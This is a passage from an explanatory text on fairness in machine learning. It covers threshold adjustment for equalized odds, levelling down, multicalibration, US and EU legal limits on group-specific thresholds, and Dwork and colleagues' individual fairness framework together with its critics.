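Raising B's true positive rate to 80% would mean approving half of the B applicants whom the network refused, which would push B's false positive rate to 60%. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, it is cheaper to bring A down to B's level. The bank keeps the network's decision for an A applicant with probability 2/3, approves outright with probability 1/15 and refuses outright with probability 4/15:

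TPR in A = 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/15 = 0.6
FPR in A = 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/15 = 0.2

Equalized odds now holds. On average, the rule denies loans to about 13 of the 50 A applicants whom the network approved and gives loans to about 3 of the 50 it refused. Accuracy in A falls from 80% to 70%. Decisions in B don't change, so nobody in B gains.

The disadvantaged group can gain when neither group has the better rates on both counts. For the bank with 200 loan applicants, the cheapest rule refuses about 15% of the A applicants whom the network approved, and approves about 11% of the B applicants whom it refused:

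| | Good borrowers approved | Future defaulters approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 80% | 30% | 76% |
| A, after | 68% | 26% | 71% |
| B, before | 64% | 16% | 74% |
| B, after | 68% | 26% | 71% |

Good borrowers in B are now 4 percentage points more likely to get a loan, but accuracy falls in both groups. As with the random mixtures in constrained training, applicants with identical files can get different decisions. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) treats this randomness and the use of group-specific thresholds as separate moral questions.

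### Choosing thresholds on a score

A score allows more adjustment than a yes-or-no output because the bank can choose a threshold for each group. Lowering a group's threshold from 1 to 0 raises its false positive and true positive rates together, tracing its ROC curve. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates. Their curves may not meet at a useful point, so the bank may have to draw one group's threshold at random from two values. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate both groups can reach is that of the group for which the network predicts less accurately. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so one fixed threshold per group is enough if the scores vary continuously.

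Hardt and colleagues prove that training without any fairness term and adjusting afterwards can come close to the best fair classifier:

loss after adjustment ≤ loss of the best fair classifier + 2√2 × d

Here d is the largest distance, across all combinations of group and label, between the distribution of the network's scores and that of the true probabilities. If d is 0.05 and the loss from a mistake is at most 1, the extra loss is at most 0.14. The theorem assumes the rates in each group are known, but in practice a developer has to estimate them from held-out data.

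The method uses only scores, labels and groups, which may not show what a correction does. In one of Hardt and colleagues' scenarios, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier on average. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which violates equalized odds. The corrected score subtracts a fixed amount for the wealthier group and adds it for the other, so equally wealthy people from different groups get different scores despite having the same chance of repaying. In another scenario, group membership predicts repayment, and the correction stops the score from using it. Hardt and colleagues prove that the statistics of scores, labels and groups can be identical in the two scenarios, so a bank needs to know why the rates differ before it can tell which correction it is making.

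### Levelling down

Making A's good borrowers worse off without helping B's is called levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness measures permit it because they capture only the gap between groups. In cancer screening, equalising detection rates this way means that doctors miss cancers in one group that the system used to find, and find no more in the other. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces this objection to the philosophers Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp, who used it against the view that equality is valuable in itself.

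The result can be worse with deep networks. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested methods that act on training or its data, including penalties, oversampling, adversarial training and synthetic images. On celebrity photographs, every existing method lowered accuracy for both men and women, averaged over 13 labels, compared with the same network without it. The gaps shrank because the better-served group lost more accuracy. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds perfectly, so anything that degrades a network can improve its fairness score.

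They recommend judging a method by its accuracy on the worst-off group and collecting more data for that group. Their own method imitates collecting more data by generating new images that blend a photograph with similar ones. The groups are men and women in the first test below, and the four combinations of sex and label in the second. The gap is the difference in true positive rates between men and women.

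| Training data | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images, two groups | Standard | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 |
| 10,000 images, two groups | New images | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 |
| 160,000 images, four groups | Standard | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 |
| 160,000 images, four groups | New images | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 |

In the first test, accuracy rose slightly for the worst-off group but the gap widened, so a developer who watched only the gap would have rejected the method. That improvement is too small to be strong evidence for the method. The improvement in the second test was substantial, though overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

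Hardt and colleagues defend equal error rates as an incentive to make better predictions. Under equalized odds, the bank in the mixing example loses good customers in A for as long as its predictions in B are poor, so it has a reason to collect better information about B. This shifts the burden of uncertainty from B to the bank, but only if better information exists and the bank can afford to get it. In the meantime, good borrowers in A bear part of that burden. A philosophical defense is that levelling down may be fairer and still be the wrong choice, because fairness isn't all that matters. This supports equality as a value, but it doesn't give a hospital a reason to miss cancers for the sake of equal error rates.

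*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates levelling down that a method causes from losses that limited resources make unavoidable. If a bank can fund only 90 loans, any extra loan for B has to come from A, so A's loss at least benefits B. In the mixing example, the bank approved 90 people before the adjustment and 80 after it, so limited funds cannot explain the loss.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. Suppose the bank in the mixing example requires a true positive rate of at least 70%. Group A already meets it. In B, the bank approves a quarter of the people whom the network refused, which raises approvals from 30 to 35 among good borrowers and from 10 to 20 among future defaulters. Nobody in A is worse off, but the bank makes ten more bad loans. If it had the network's scores, it could choose whom to add and might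 do better. *OxonFair* (2024) presents a software toolkit that lets developers set such minimums, and demonstrates one of 70% on photographs of skin conditions. Tan and colleagues use a related "no harm" condition, under which no group may have a higher error than it had with standard training. The mixing rule fails this condition because it raises A's error from 20% to 30%.

Legal rules can have the same weakness as the formulas. Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed in a legal settlement to reduce differences in who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. Nothing in the settlement's measures prevented this.

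### Is adjustment as good as fair training?

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether such a simple method is inferior to building fairness into training, as many researchers had assumed. They used about 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, mostly from the US census. They thought earlier comparisons were flawed because researchers had let one method leave a small gap while requiring the adjusted model to have none, and had started the methods from models of different quality.

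To remove the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the most accurate adjustment for any permitted gap. To remove the second, they "unprocessed" every model, including those trained for fairness, by choosing the thresholds for each group that made it as accurate as possible, regardless of fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are. They then picked the model with the most accurate scores and adjusted it to each level of fairness.

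Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of the five census tasks, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 settings each. The adjusted model matched or beat all of them at every size of gap, within the margin of error. It was also quick to produce, while the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues made training take roughly ten times as long. Fair training still helped on three of the five tasks, where the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed.

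The result applies only partly to deep networks. The study tested neural networks on tables, but not on images or text, and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, gave the best scores on every census task. Cruz and Hardt suggest that adjustment works so well on tables because the best scores there are already close to the true probabilities, as the theorem requires. A network that recognizes only 41% of blond men is far from meeting that condition. Thresholds also cannot change the order of people within a group. If the network gives a blond man a lower score than a dark-haired man, no threshold for men classifies both correctly, but a better-trained network might.

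Veldanda and colleagues used a separate threshold for each sex in every network they tested, and adding a fairness penalty with early stopping still lowered the largest network's error. A training method for deep networks should therefore have to outperform output adjustment alone, though developers can also combine adjustment with any training method.

### Multicalibration

Output adjustment can also correct the scores themselves. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known way of doing this in *Multicalibration* (2018). Ordinary calibration within groups covers a few groups, such as men and women. Multicalibration covers a large collection of overlapping groups, such as young women or self-employed men over 50, so it also guards against fairness gerrymandering within that collection. For every group g in the collection and every score s, it requires

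|P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) − s| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance and "G = g" means that the person belongs to g, possibly along with other groups.

Suppose 1,000 people out of 10,000 have a score of 0.6, and 60% of them repay, so the score looks right. But 200 of them are young women, of whom 75% repay. The correction is a loop:

1. Search the collection for a group and a score where the average outcome differs from the score by more than α.
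2. Shift the scores of those people by the difference. Here the young women move from 0.6 to 0.75.
3. Search again, and stop when no such group remains.

The other 800 people repay at a rate of about 56%, which is within 0.05 of their score, so with α = 0.05 the loop does not shift it. Each shift lowers the average squared error of the scores by the share of people it affects times the square of the shift, here 0.02 × 0.15² = 0.00045. The error cannot fall below zero, so the loop must end. If it corrects only sets that hold at least 1% of the people, it needs at most 1/(0.01 × 0.05²) = 40,000 shifts.

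Unlike equalized odds, multicalibration makes scores more accurate overall, but it doesn't equalize error rates. By Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, it usually can't when base rates differ between groups. It also requires enough held-out data from every group and a way to infer each person's group from the available inputs.

Large networks may already be close to multicalibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. Suppose the best network of a certain size is badly calibrated for some group that a small network can recognize. Adding the small network as a correction would produce a slightly larger network with a clearly lower squared error. The error can fall by that much only a limited number of times as networks grow, so the best network can be this badly calibrated at only a limited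 number of sizes. The argument assumes that training finds the network with the lowest error on the whole population, which nobody can guarantee, and it doesn't cover a network that has memorized its training data.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested the correction on tabular, image and text data. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be nearly multicalibrated already, and gained little. The correction did help poorly calibrated models, and it could help large image and language models. Sometimes ordinary calibration, which ignores groups, produced much of the same improvement. A developer can therefore start by checking a network's overall calibration, though a good result doesn't rule out a problem in one small group.

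### Knowing the group at decision time

The main objection to group-specific thresholds is that the bank must know each new applicant's group when it decides. It may not have that information, and the law may forbid using it. A network can estimate the group instead, as in Lohaus and colleagues' two-headed design, but applicants whose group it estimates wrongly then get the threshold meant for another group. Networks trained with a fairness penalty may also use group membership implicitly, so a bank that avoids group-specific thresholds may still treat groups differently.

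American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification). Setting a different threshold for each group is close to a textbook case of disparate treatment. In 1991, Congress amended Title VII of the Civil Rights Act to forbid employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment-related tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, Regulation B bars banks from considering race or sex in a credit decision, with narrow exceptions. Except in mortgage lending, it also generally bars them from asking applicants about either, which makes gaps between groups hard to measure.

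Disparate-impact law creates the opposite incentive, because Title VII makes an employer liable for a test that disproportionately screens out one group, unless the test is job-related and necessary for the business. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in them, holding that the city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but it left Title VII's provision in place because an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

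European law has recently become more permissive about collecting the data. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process especially sensitive personal data, such as race, religion and health, to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Article 4a does not require these additional groups to look for bias.

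The permission applies only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate. The organization must restrict access and reuse, prevent other parties from accessing the data, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Providers can rely on the permission before their main obligations begin. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring.

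Article 4a is better suited to fairness methods that need sensitive data only temporarily. A bank can use applicants' ethnicity to measure a gap or to train a network with a penalty, and then delete the data. Group-specific thresholds require the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the bank uses them, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. The article also covers only whether an organization may process the data. European equality law determines whether it may then hold two applicants to different thresholds. Sex and age are not on the list of especially sensitive data, so a bank needs only an ordinary legal basis under data protection law to compare men with women.

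## Fairness through awareness: treating similar people similarly

Group-specific thresholds and multicalibration both adjust averages over groups of people. If a bank refuses a creditworthy woman a loan, approving another woman doesn't help her. Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues define it, instead limits how differently a classifier may treat any two people.

### The metric and the condition

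The framework starts with a similarity metric d, which gives a distance d(x, y) between any two people. The metric depends on the task, since two people may be similar as borrowers but very different as patients. The classifier must treat two people identically if the distance between them is 0, while a distance of 1 puts no limit on how differently it may treat them. Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public and open to revision. They expect that a regulator would usually impose it, or a civil rights organization would propose it.

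The "awareness" in the title refers to this metric. Unlike fairness through blindness, the framework lets the metric's designers consider the protected attribute. They could decide, for example, that an exam score means something different for students who had no access to test preparation.

The classifier M gives each person a probability for every possible outcome, and a random draw settles the decision. The Lipschitz condition, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), limits the difference between two people's probabilities to at most the distance d between them. For a yes-or-no decision, D is usually the difference between their approval probabilities. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives the example of two college applicants with similar grades and test scores from the same high school. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the metric doesn't include wealth, so the distance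 between them is 0.01. If the system gives them admission probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the difference of 0.2 violates the condition.

Two people are therefore enough to prove a violation, whereas proving a gap between groups takes a large sample. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any notion of individual fairness should have this property, so that every failure produces finite evidence. In practice, the two applicants would also need to know the metric and their probabilities, because one acceptance and one rejection reveal neither.

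The random draw is necessary because a definite yes and a definite no differ by 1, so without it, any two people less than 1 apart would have to get the same decision. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, prove more generally that if a rule gives definite decisions and uses every possible outcome, some people who are close together must get different decisions. Fleisher mentions a related legal objection, that treating like cases alike in this strict sense would forbid a minimum driving age. A drawback of the draw, as with other randomized rules, is that identical applicants can get different decisions.

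Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter D, which compares probabilities by their ratio. For every outcome a, it requires

P(M(x) = a) ≤ e^d(x, y) × P(M(y) = a)

This matters for rare outcomes. If two people are 0.1 apart and one has a 1% chance of being flagged for fraud, limiting the ordinary difference between their chances allows the other a chance of up to 11%, while limiting the ratio allows only about 1.1%.

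### The best fair rule as a linear program

A classifier that gives everyone the same probabilities always satisfies the condition, because the difference between any two people's probabilities is then zero. Such a classifier may be useless, so the framework also includes a loss function that expresses what the decision-maker wants. The task is to find the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition.

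Suppose a bank has three applicants. It gains 1 by lending to x, gains 2 by lending to y and loses 1 by lending to z. The distances are 0.1 between x and y, 0.3 between y and z, and 0.4 between x and z. Writing p for each applicant's probability of a loan, the bank has to

maximize p_x + 2p_y − p_z
subject to |p_x − p_y| ≤ 0.1, |p_y − p_z| ≤ 0.3, |p_x − p_z| ≤ 0.4

with every probability between 0 and 1. Without the constraints, the bank would lend to x and y, refuse z and gain 3. The best fair probabilities are 1, 1 and 0.7, which are worth 1 + 2 − 0.7 = 2.3. Reducing z's chance by another 0.1 would save 0.1, but the bank would also have to reduce y's chance by 0.1, which costs 0.2. If the bank couldn't randomize, it would have to lend to all three, for a gain of 2, or to nobody.

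The condition can also hurt good applicants. If lending to z loses 4 instead of 1, the best fair probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, worth 1.0. Applicant x's chance of a loan falls from 100% to 40% only because x somewhat resembles z.

Since the objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, standard software can find the exact optimum without the convergence problems of constrained network training. However, each pair of people adds a constraint, and a list of 10,000 applicants contains about 50 million pairs.

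Dwork and colleagues designed the framework so that nobody has to trust the decision-maker. Their example comes from a 2010 newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, and a credit card company that used the segments to choose which cards to show them. In the framework, the tracking network would assign people to segments at random, with probabilities that satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The card company could express its preferences through the loss function, but it would see only each person's segment. The condition would still hold whatever the company did with the segment, because further processing cannot make two people's probabilities more different.

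### Three cases against demographic parity alone

Demographic parity also gives people some protection from an untrustworthy decision-maker. But Dwork and colleagues describe three ways a classifier can satisfy parity and still be plainly unfair to individuals. In each, S is a protected group.

An employer can hire equal shares of two groups and still accidentally choose the weaker candidates from one of them. Suppose the most talented students in S go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer who looks for talent among finance graduates will then hire the weaker candidates from S. Hiding group membership would not help, because the mistake comes from ignoring it.

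An employer can also deliberately choose unqualified members of S and later point to their poor results to justify excluding the group. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They report a milder version in which auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones.

Finally, parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. An advertiser can show a product to the same share of S as of everyone else, but choose members of S who are likely to want it and people outside S who are unlikely to. If the advertiser chooses equal numbers from each group, and 40% of those in S click but 1% of the others do, about 98% of the clicks come from S. The advertiser then knows that nearly everyone who clicked belongs to S, even though showing the ad satisfied parity.

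### When individual fairness produces parity

The Lipschitz condition limits how differently a classifier can treat two groups, even though its definition does not involve groups. The limit depends on how far apart the groups are under the metric, which Dwork and colleagues measure by the earthmover distance. We can picture each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible types of people. Moving a share of one pile takes work equal to that share multiplied by the distance moved, and the earthmover distance is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other.

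"Fairness Through Awareness" proves that no fair rule can produce a gap in approval rates larger than the earthmover distance between the groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some fair rule produces a gap equal to the earthmover distance.

For example, take two types of applicant, u and v, at a distance of 0.5. Group S is 70% u and 30% v, and group T is 30% u and 70% v. Turning S into T means moving 40% of it over a distance of 0.5, so the earthmover distance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Calculating the gap directly gives the same answer:

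(0.7p_u + 0.3p_v) − (0.3p_u + 0.7p_v) = 0.4 × (p_u − p_v) ≤ 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

A bank reaches the limit by approving every u and half of the v's, which gives approval rates of 85% in S and 65% in T.

The theorem also applies to the bank with 200 loan applicants if the metric is the difference between their scores. The scores of 0.8 and 0.3 are 0.5 apart, and the groups differ by 20% of their members, so no fair rule could produce a gap of more than 10 points. The bank's actual gap is 20 points because its threshold approves every applicant with one score and rejects every applicant with the other, even though the scores are only 0.5 apart.

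### Fair affirmative action

If the metric places two groups far apart, the Lipschitz condition allows a classifier to treat them very differently. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a lender advertising two loan offers, one better than the other, to a group S of 100 people and a group T of 900. The metric separates people into two clusters by something like credit score. The lower cluster has 90 people from S and 90 from T, and the upper cluster has 10 from S and 810 from T. People within a cluster are almost identical under the metric, and the distance between the clusters is 1.

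The lender may fairly show the better offer only to the upper cluster, so 90% of T and 10% of S would see it. Without violating the condition, a hostile lender could also replace the worse offer with a message designed to drive people away. It would then lose 90% of its potential customers in S but only 10% in T.

Adding a parity requirement to the linear program does not solve this. To give S the better offer as often as T, the lender has to give it to people in the lower cluster, and the condition then requires the lender to treat the 90 people from T in that cluster the same way. If all of S were in the lower cluster, the lender could do little to meet both requirements except show everyone the same mix of offers.

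The proposed solution, which Dwork and colleagues call fair affirmative action, drops the Lipschitz condition between the groups and keeps it within each. It has two steps:

1. Match every member of S to members of T, at random if necessary, so that S as a whole is spread evenly over T at the lowest total distance.
2. Solve the linear program for T alone, with a loss function that also counts the matched members of S. Each member of S then gets the treatment of their match.

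In the example, the 10 people from S in the upper cluster are matched to people from T in the same cluster. Each of the other 90 gets a match in the upper cluster with probability 8/9 and in the lower one with probability 1/9. If the lender shows the better offer to the upper cluster of T and to everyone in S whose match is in that cluster, the offer reaches 810 of T's 900 members and, on average, 90 of S's 100, which is 90% of each group.

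The 90 members of T's lower cluster lose out, because they never see the better offer, while people from S with similar credit scores see it 8 times out of 9. Dwork and colleagues prove that violations of this kind, averaged over S, are no larger than the average distance between people and their matches, which is 0.8 here. They also suggest changing the metric so that the strongest members of S count as similar to the strongest members of T. This makes sense if the original metric misses potential that people had no chance to develop.

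### The link to differential privacy

The Lipschitz condition generalizes differential privacy, a standard way of publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data. A differentially private system adds randomness to its answers so that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any answer. To recover this definition, replace the people x and y with whole databases, compare probabilities by their ratio, and set

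d(x, y) = ε × (number of records in which x and y differ)

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. So differential privacy requires similar answers for similar databases, just as fairness through awareness requires similar decisions for similar people.

Dwork and colleagues use the link to apply the exponential mechanism, a privacy technique that is faster than the linear program. It replaces each person x with a person y drawn with probability proportional to e^−d(x, y), so close substitutes are the most likely. The average distance between people and their substitutes stays bounded if people differ in only a few independent dimensions, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some loss is unavoidable, because in the worst case the loss of any fair mapping of this kind grows at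 least in proportion to the number of dimensions.

### Who sets the metric

All these results take the metric as given, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying one is among the hardest parts of their approach. They argue that institutions already use metrics, such as credit scores for loans or combinations of grades and test scores for college admission, and that making these public would be progress. They suggest that machine learning could supply distances between members of the same group, while comparisons across groups may need human judgment.

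In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva (2024) argues that there is no principled way to choose the similarity metric. If a predictive model decides which features make people similar, somebody has to check whether that model is fair, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric. Several models may also predict equally well from different features but give different distances between people. Dwork and colleagues had suggested that users of online services might help define their own metric. Eva objects that someone who underestimates racial bias might choose a metric that cannot detect it.

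As an alternative, Eva defends a group criterion called base rate tracking, under which the difference between two groups' average scores must equal the difference between their base rates. This needs no metric on individuals, but it depends on the labels. In the hiring example, where assessors wrongly rejected 40% of B's qualified applicants, the recorded base rates are 70% and 42%, so base rate tracking would require a 28-point gap between the average scores of two equally qualified groups. It also misses a swap of scores between a strong and a weak candidate from the same group, because the average stays the same. Eva replies that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect such swaps if there were many of them, but this does not help a single candidate whose score the developer swapped.

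Fleisher's more basic objection is that a metric presupposes the moral judgments it is supposed to provide. One university trains a system on its admissions committee's past decisions, which favored white applicants, so the system learns to favor them too. This preference even helps it pick students who will succeed by the usual measures, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. Another university's system adds points to Black applicants' test scores, so that a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 count as similar. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric that takes race into account. Deciding which metric is acceptable requires a prior judgment about fairness, so the condition cannot define fairness.

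The best reply, which Fleisher considers promising, is that the metric only records judgments people have already made, and the condition applies them consistently to everyone. This is still useful because a university that has to publish its distances exposes those judgments to criticism.

Some judgments may not fit into a single number. Fleisher describes an admissions committee that cannot choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Both have the same grades and a test score of 1300. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, but the committee is still undecided. If merit were measured by distance from an ideal student, Bridget and Claire would have to be equally far from the ideal both before and after the retake. No set of distances allows this, because Claire's higher score moves her closer to the ideal while Bridget stays where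 she was.

The argument shows that no metric can reproduce the committee's preferences exactly. It is a weaker objection to the Lipschitz condition, which uses distances only as upper limits on how differently two people are treated. The committee could agree that the two applicants' chances must be within 5 percentage points of each other without deciding who is better.

### Prejudice in the metric

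Researchers who try to learn a metric often ask people to judge how similar two individuals are, or whether a system has treated them fairly. Fleisher warns that these judges may share the biases that the metric is meant to correct, often without knowing it. Averaging more people's judgments reduces random errors but not shared ones. If 100 judges each misjudge a distance by about 0.2 at random, their average is off by about 0.02. If they all place members of one group 0.1 too far from everyone else, the average is still off by 0.1, and the classifier may then treat that group 10 points worse.

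Fleisher recommends checking group criteria as well, since a small bias in many distances may become visible only in the totals. In the example, the bias could appear as a gap of up to 10 points in approval rates. This check works only if the auditor has some reason to think the true gap should be smaller, which again depends on assumptions about the groups.

### Whether similar treatment is enough

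Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly is at best necessary for fairness, not sufficient. A college that rejects every applicant meets this standard. So does a court whose software adds the same unjustified amount to every defendant's risk score, because the differences between defendants stay the same. Fleisher is not convinced by the objection that these decisions are wrong for some reason other than unfairness, since a qualified student who called the blanket rejection unfair would be using the word correctly.

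The framework's loss function is a partial safeguard because it penalizes useless rules. A college that needs students, for example, will not reject them all. But this protects applicants only as long as their interests coincide with the decision-maker's, and the framework was meant to work even if the decision-maker is hostile.

Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows what a hostile one can do. Start with a fair classifier and change its scores by any rule that never moves two scores further apart. The new classifier still satisfies the Lipschitz condition. One such rule folds the scale, reversing the order of scores within a chosen range and moving everyone above that range down. With a fold between 0.6 and 0.8, the scores change as follows:

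| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Score after folding | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If most members of group S have fair scores between 0.6 and 0.8, the strongest of them now rank below the weakest. Dwork and colleagues wanted their condition to prevent this self-fulfilling prophecy. The attack also takes 0.4 from everyone with a fair score above 0.8, whatever their group, so it is attractive only if the groups are unevenly spread over the scores or the attacker does not mind harming other people too. Räz notes that group criteria would block some of these manipulations.

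Fleisher concludes that individual fairness should be one tool among several. A clear violation of individual fairness is evidence that a system is unfair, but satisfying it is weaker evidence that the system is fair, and other tests can outweigh that evidence.

### Whether the conflict with group fairness is real

Using both kinds of criteria together seems to run into a conflict. If an employer adjusts its model to interview more women, a rejected man can point to women with very similar qualifications who got interviews. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that such disputes are really about why the groups differ, and that each explanation supports an individual measure as well as a group measure:

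| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric on unadjusted features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

Suppose a college believes that disadvantage lowers the scores of applicants from group A by an average of 100 points on the SAT, the American admissions test. It can require demographic parity or use a metric that counts an applicant from A with 1500 points as similar to one from B with 1600. Either way, an applicant from B may lose a place to someone with a lower score. To object, that applicant has to dispute the college's belief about disadvantage, and appealing to individual fairness doesn't strengthen the objection.

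The earthmover theorem supports this. Suppose group A's scores have the same distribution as group B's but are 100 points lower, and the metric counts 100 points as a distance of 0.1. The earthmover distance between the groups is then 0.1, so a rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can produce a gap of up to 10 percentage points in their rates of positive outcomes. Adjusting for the 100-point difference reduces the earthmover distance to zero, and every rule that satisfies the condition then also satisfies demographic parity.

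Binns also rejects the idea that only individual fairness treats people as individuals. People with the same features get the same probabilities, so a metric still generalizes from one person to others, though in finer categories than sex or race. Someone who wants every case judged only on its own facts has a reason to reject automated decisions altogether.

This argument resolves the conflict only for people who agree on the cause. Friedler and colleagues explain why data alone may not produce that agreement. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on from the available measurements. A college may care about perseverance, for example, but have only a questionnaire in which applicants describe themselves. Since nobody can observe the qualities directly, any guarantee of fairness needs an assumption about them.

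One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that measured distances are close to the true ones. A rule that is fair by the measured distances is then approximately fair by the true ones. If the two kinds of distance never differ by more than 0.05, two people who are truly 0.1 apart appear at most 0.15 apart, so a fair rule keeps their probabilities within 0.15 of each other. This guarantee fails under structural bias. In the hiring example, two equally qualified applicants from different groups can have recorded chances of 0.70 and 0.42, and a metric based on those records would allow the company to give them probabilities that differ by 0.28.

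The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities. Giving the groups similar decisions then guarantees that the process as a whole does not discriminate between them, however distorted the measurements are. But if the groups do differ in the relevant qualities, giving them similar decisions disadvantages the better-qualified group. Friedler and colleagues add that people can adopt this assumption as a policy without believing it, if they think a decision should ignore differences outside anyone's control.

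Neither argument removes the mathematical conflicts between criteria. If a college keeps the unadjusted metric and also requires demographic parity, only trivial rules may satisfy both, as in the lender example. Binns and Friedler et al. show that the two requirements rest on different beliefs about the same groups, so a developer should decide which belief the evidence supports before combining them.

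### From a list of people to a network

Even with an agreed metric, the linear program's solution is a table with one row for each person on the list, so it cannot classify new people. Dwork and colleagues note that if the list is only a sample, extending the solution to everyone else is a further problem.

Suppose a fourth applicant, w, comes to the bank and is 0.15 from both y and z. The table gives y a probability of 1 and z a probability of 0.7. To satisfy the condition with both, w's probability must be at least 1 − 0.15 and at most 0.7 + 0.15, so it must be exactly 0.85. A network trained to reproduce the table could fit all three rows perfectly and still give w a probability of 0.2, because its training data included no one between y and z.

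The bank could solve the program again with w on the list, but this might change the probabilities of x, y and z, who may already have their decisions. Or it could give each new applicant the probabilities of the nearest person on the list. Dwork and colleagues show that if everyone is within ε of someone on the list, this weakens the condition by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.05, two new applicants who are 0.1 apart could get probabilities that differ by 0.2. But when people differ in many ways, the list would have to be enormous to contain a close match for everyone. The metric also has to be a formula that works for new people, so, as Binns points out, a set of distances between the people in the training data is not enough.

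A network does give an answer for every possible input, but its outputs are not linear in its weights. If the weights replace the table's probabilities as the unknowns, the problem is no longer a linear program, and an exact optimum is not guaranteed. The condition must also hold for every pair of possible applicants, and no training set can include them all.

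## Teaching and certifying individual fairness in neural networks

To train a network for individual fairness, a developer first needs a description of which people are similar that also covers future applicants.

### Asking about a sample of pairs

Ilvento and, separately, Mukherjee and colleagues have proposed ways to learn the similarity metric from data. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), avoid learning it. They suppose that a panel of experts gives distances, possibly with some error, for a random sample of pairs. A sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair, so they ask for something weaker, which they call metric multifairness. It concerns sets of pairs, such as all pairs of a qualified applicant from group A and a qualified applicant from group B. For every set S in a chosen collection C, it requires

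average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ

where f(x) is the score, between −1 and 1, and τ is a small tolerance.

The protection depends on how specific the sets in C are. If C contained only the set of all pairs with one person from A and one from B, and A had better credit on average, the average distance would be large. A bank could then score everyone in A above everyone in B, even when the person in A was unqualified and the person in B was qualified. Kim and colleagues therefore want C to contain every set that a simple rule, such as a short decision tree, can pick out.

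Suppose the qualified pairs are 0.05 apart on average and τ is 0.05. Their scores may then differ by up to 0.1 on average, so at most a fifth of the pairs can differ by more than 0.5. Some qualified applicants could still score far below their counterparts.

The number of answers the panel has to give grows in proportion to

log(|C|/δ) / (γτ²)

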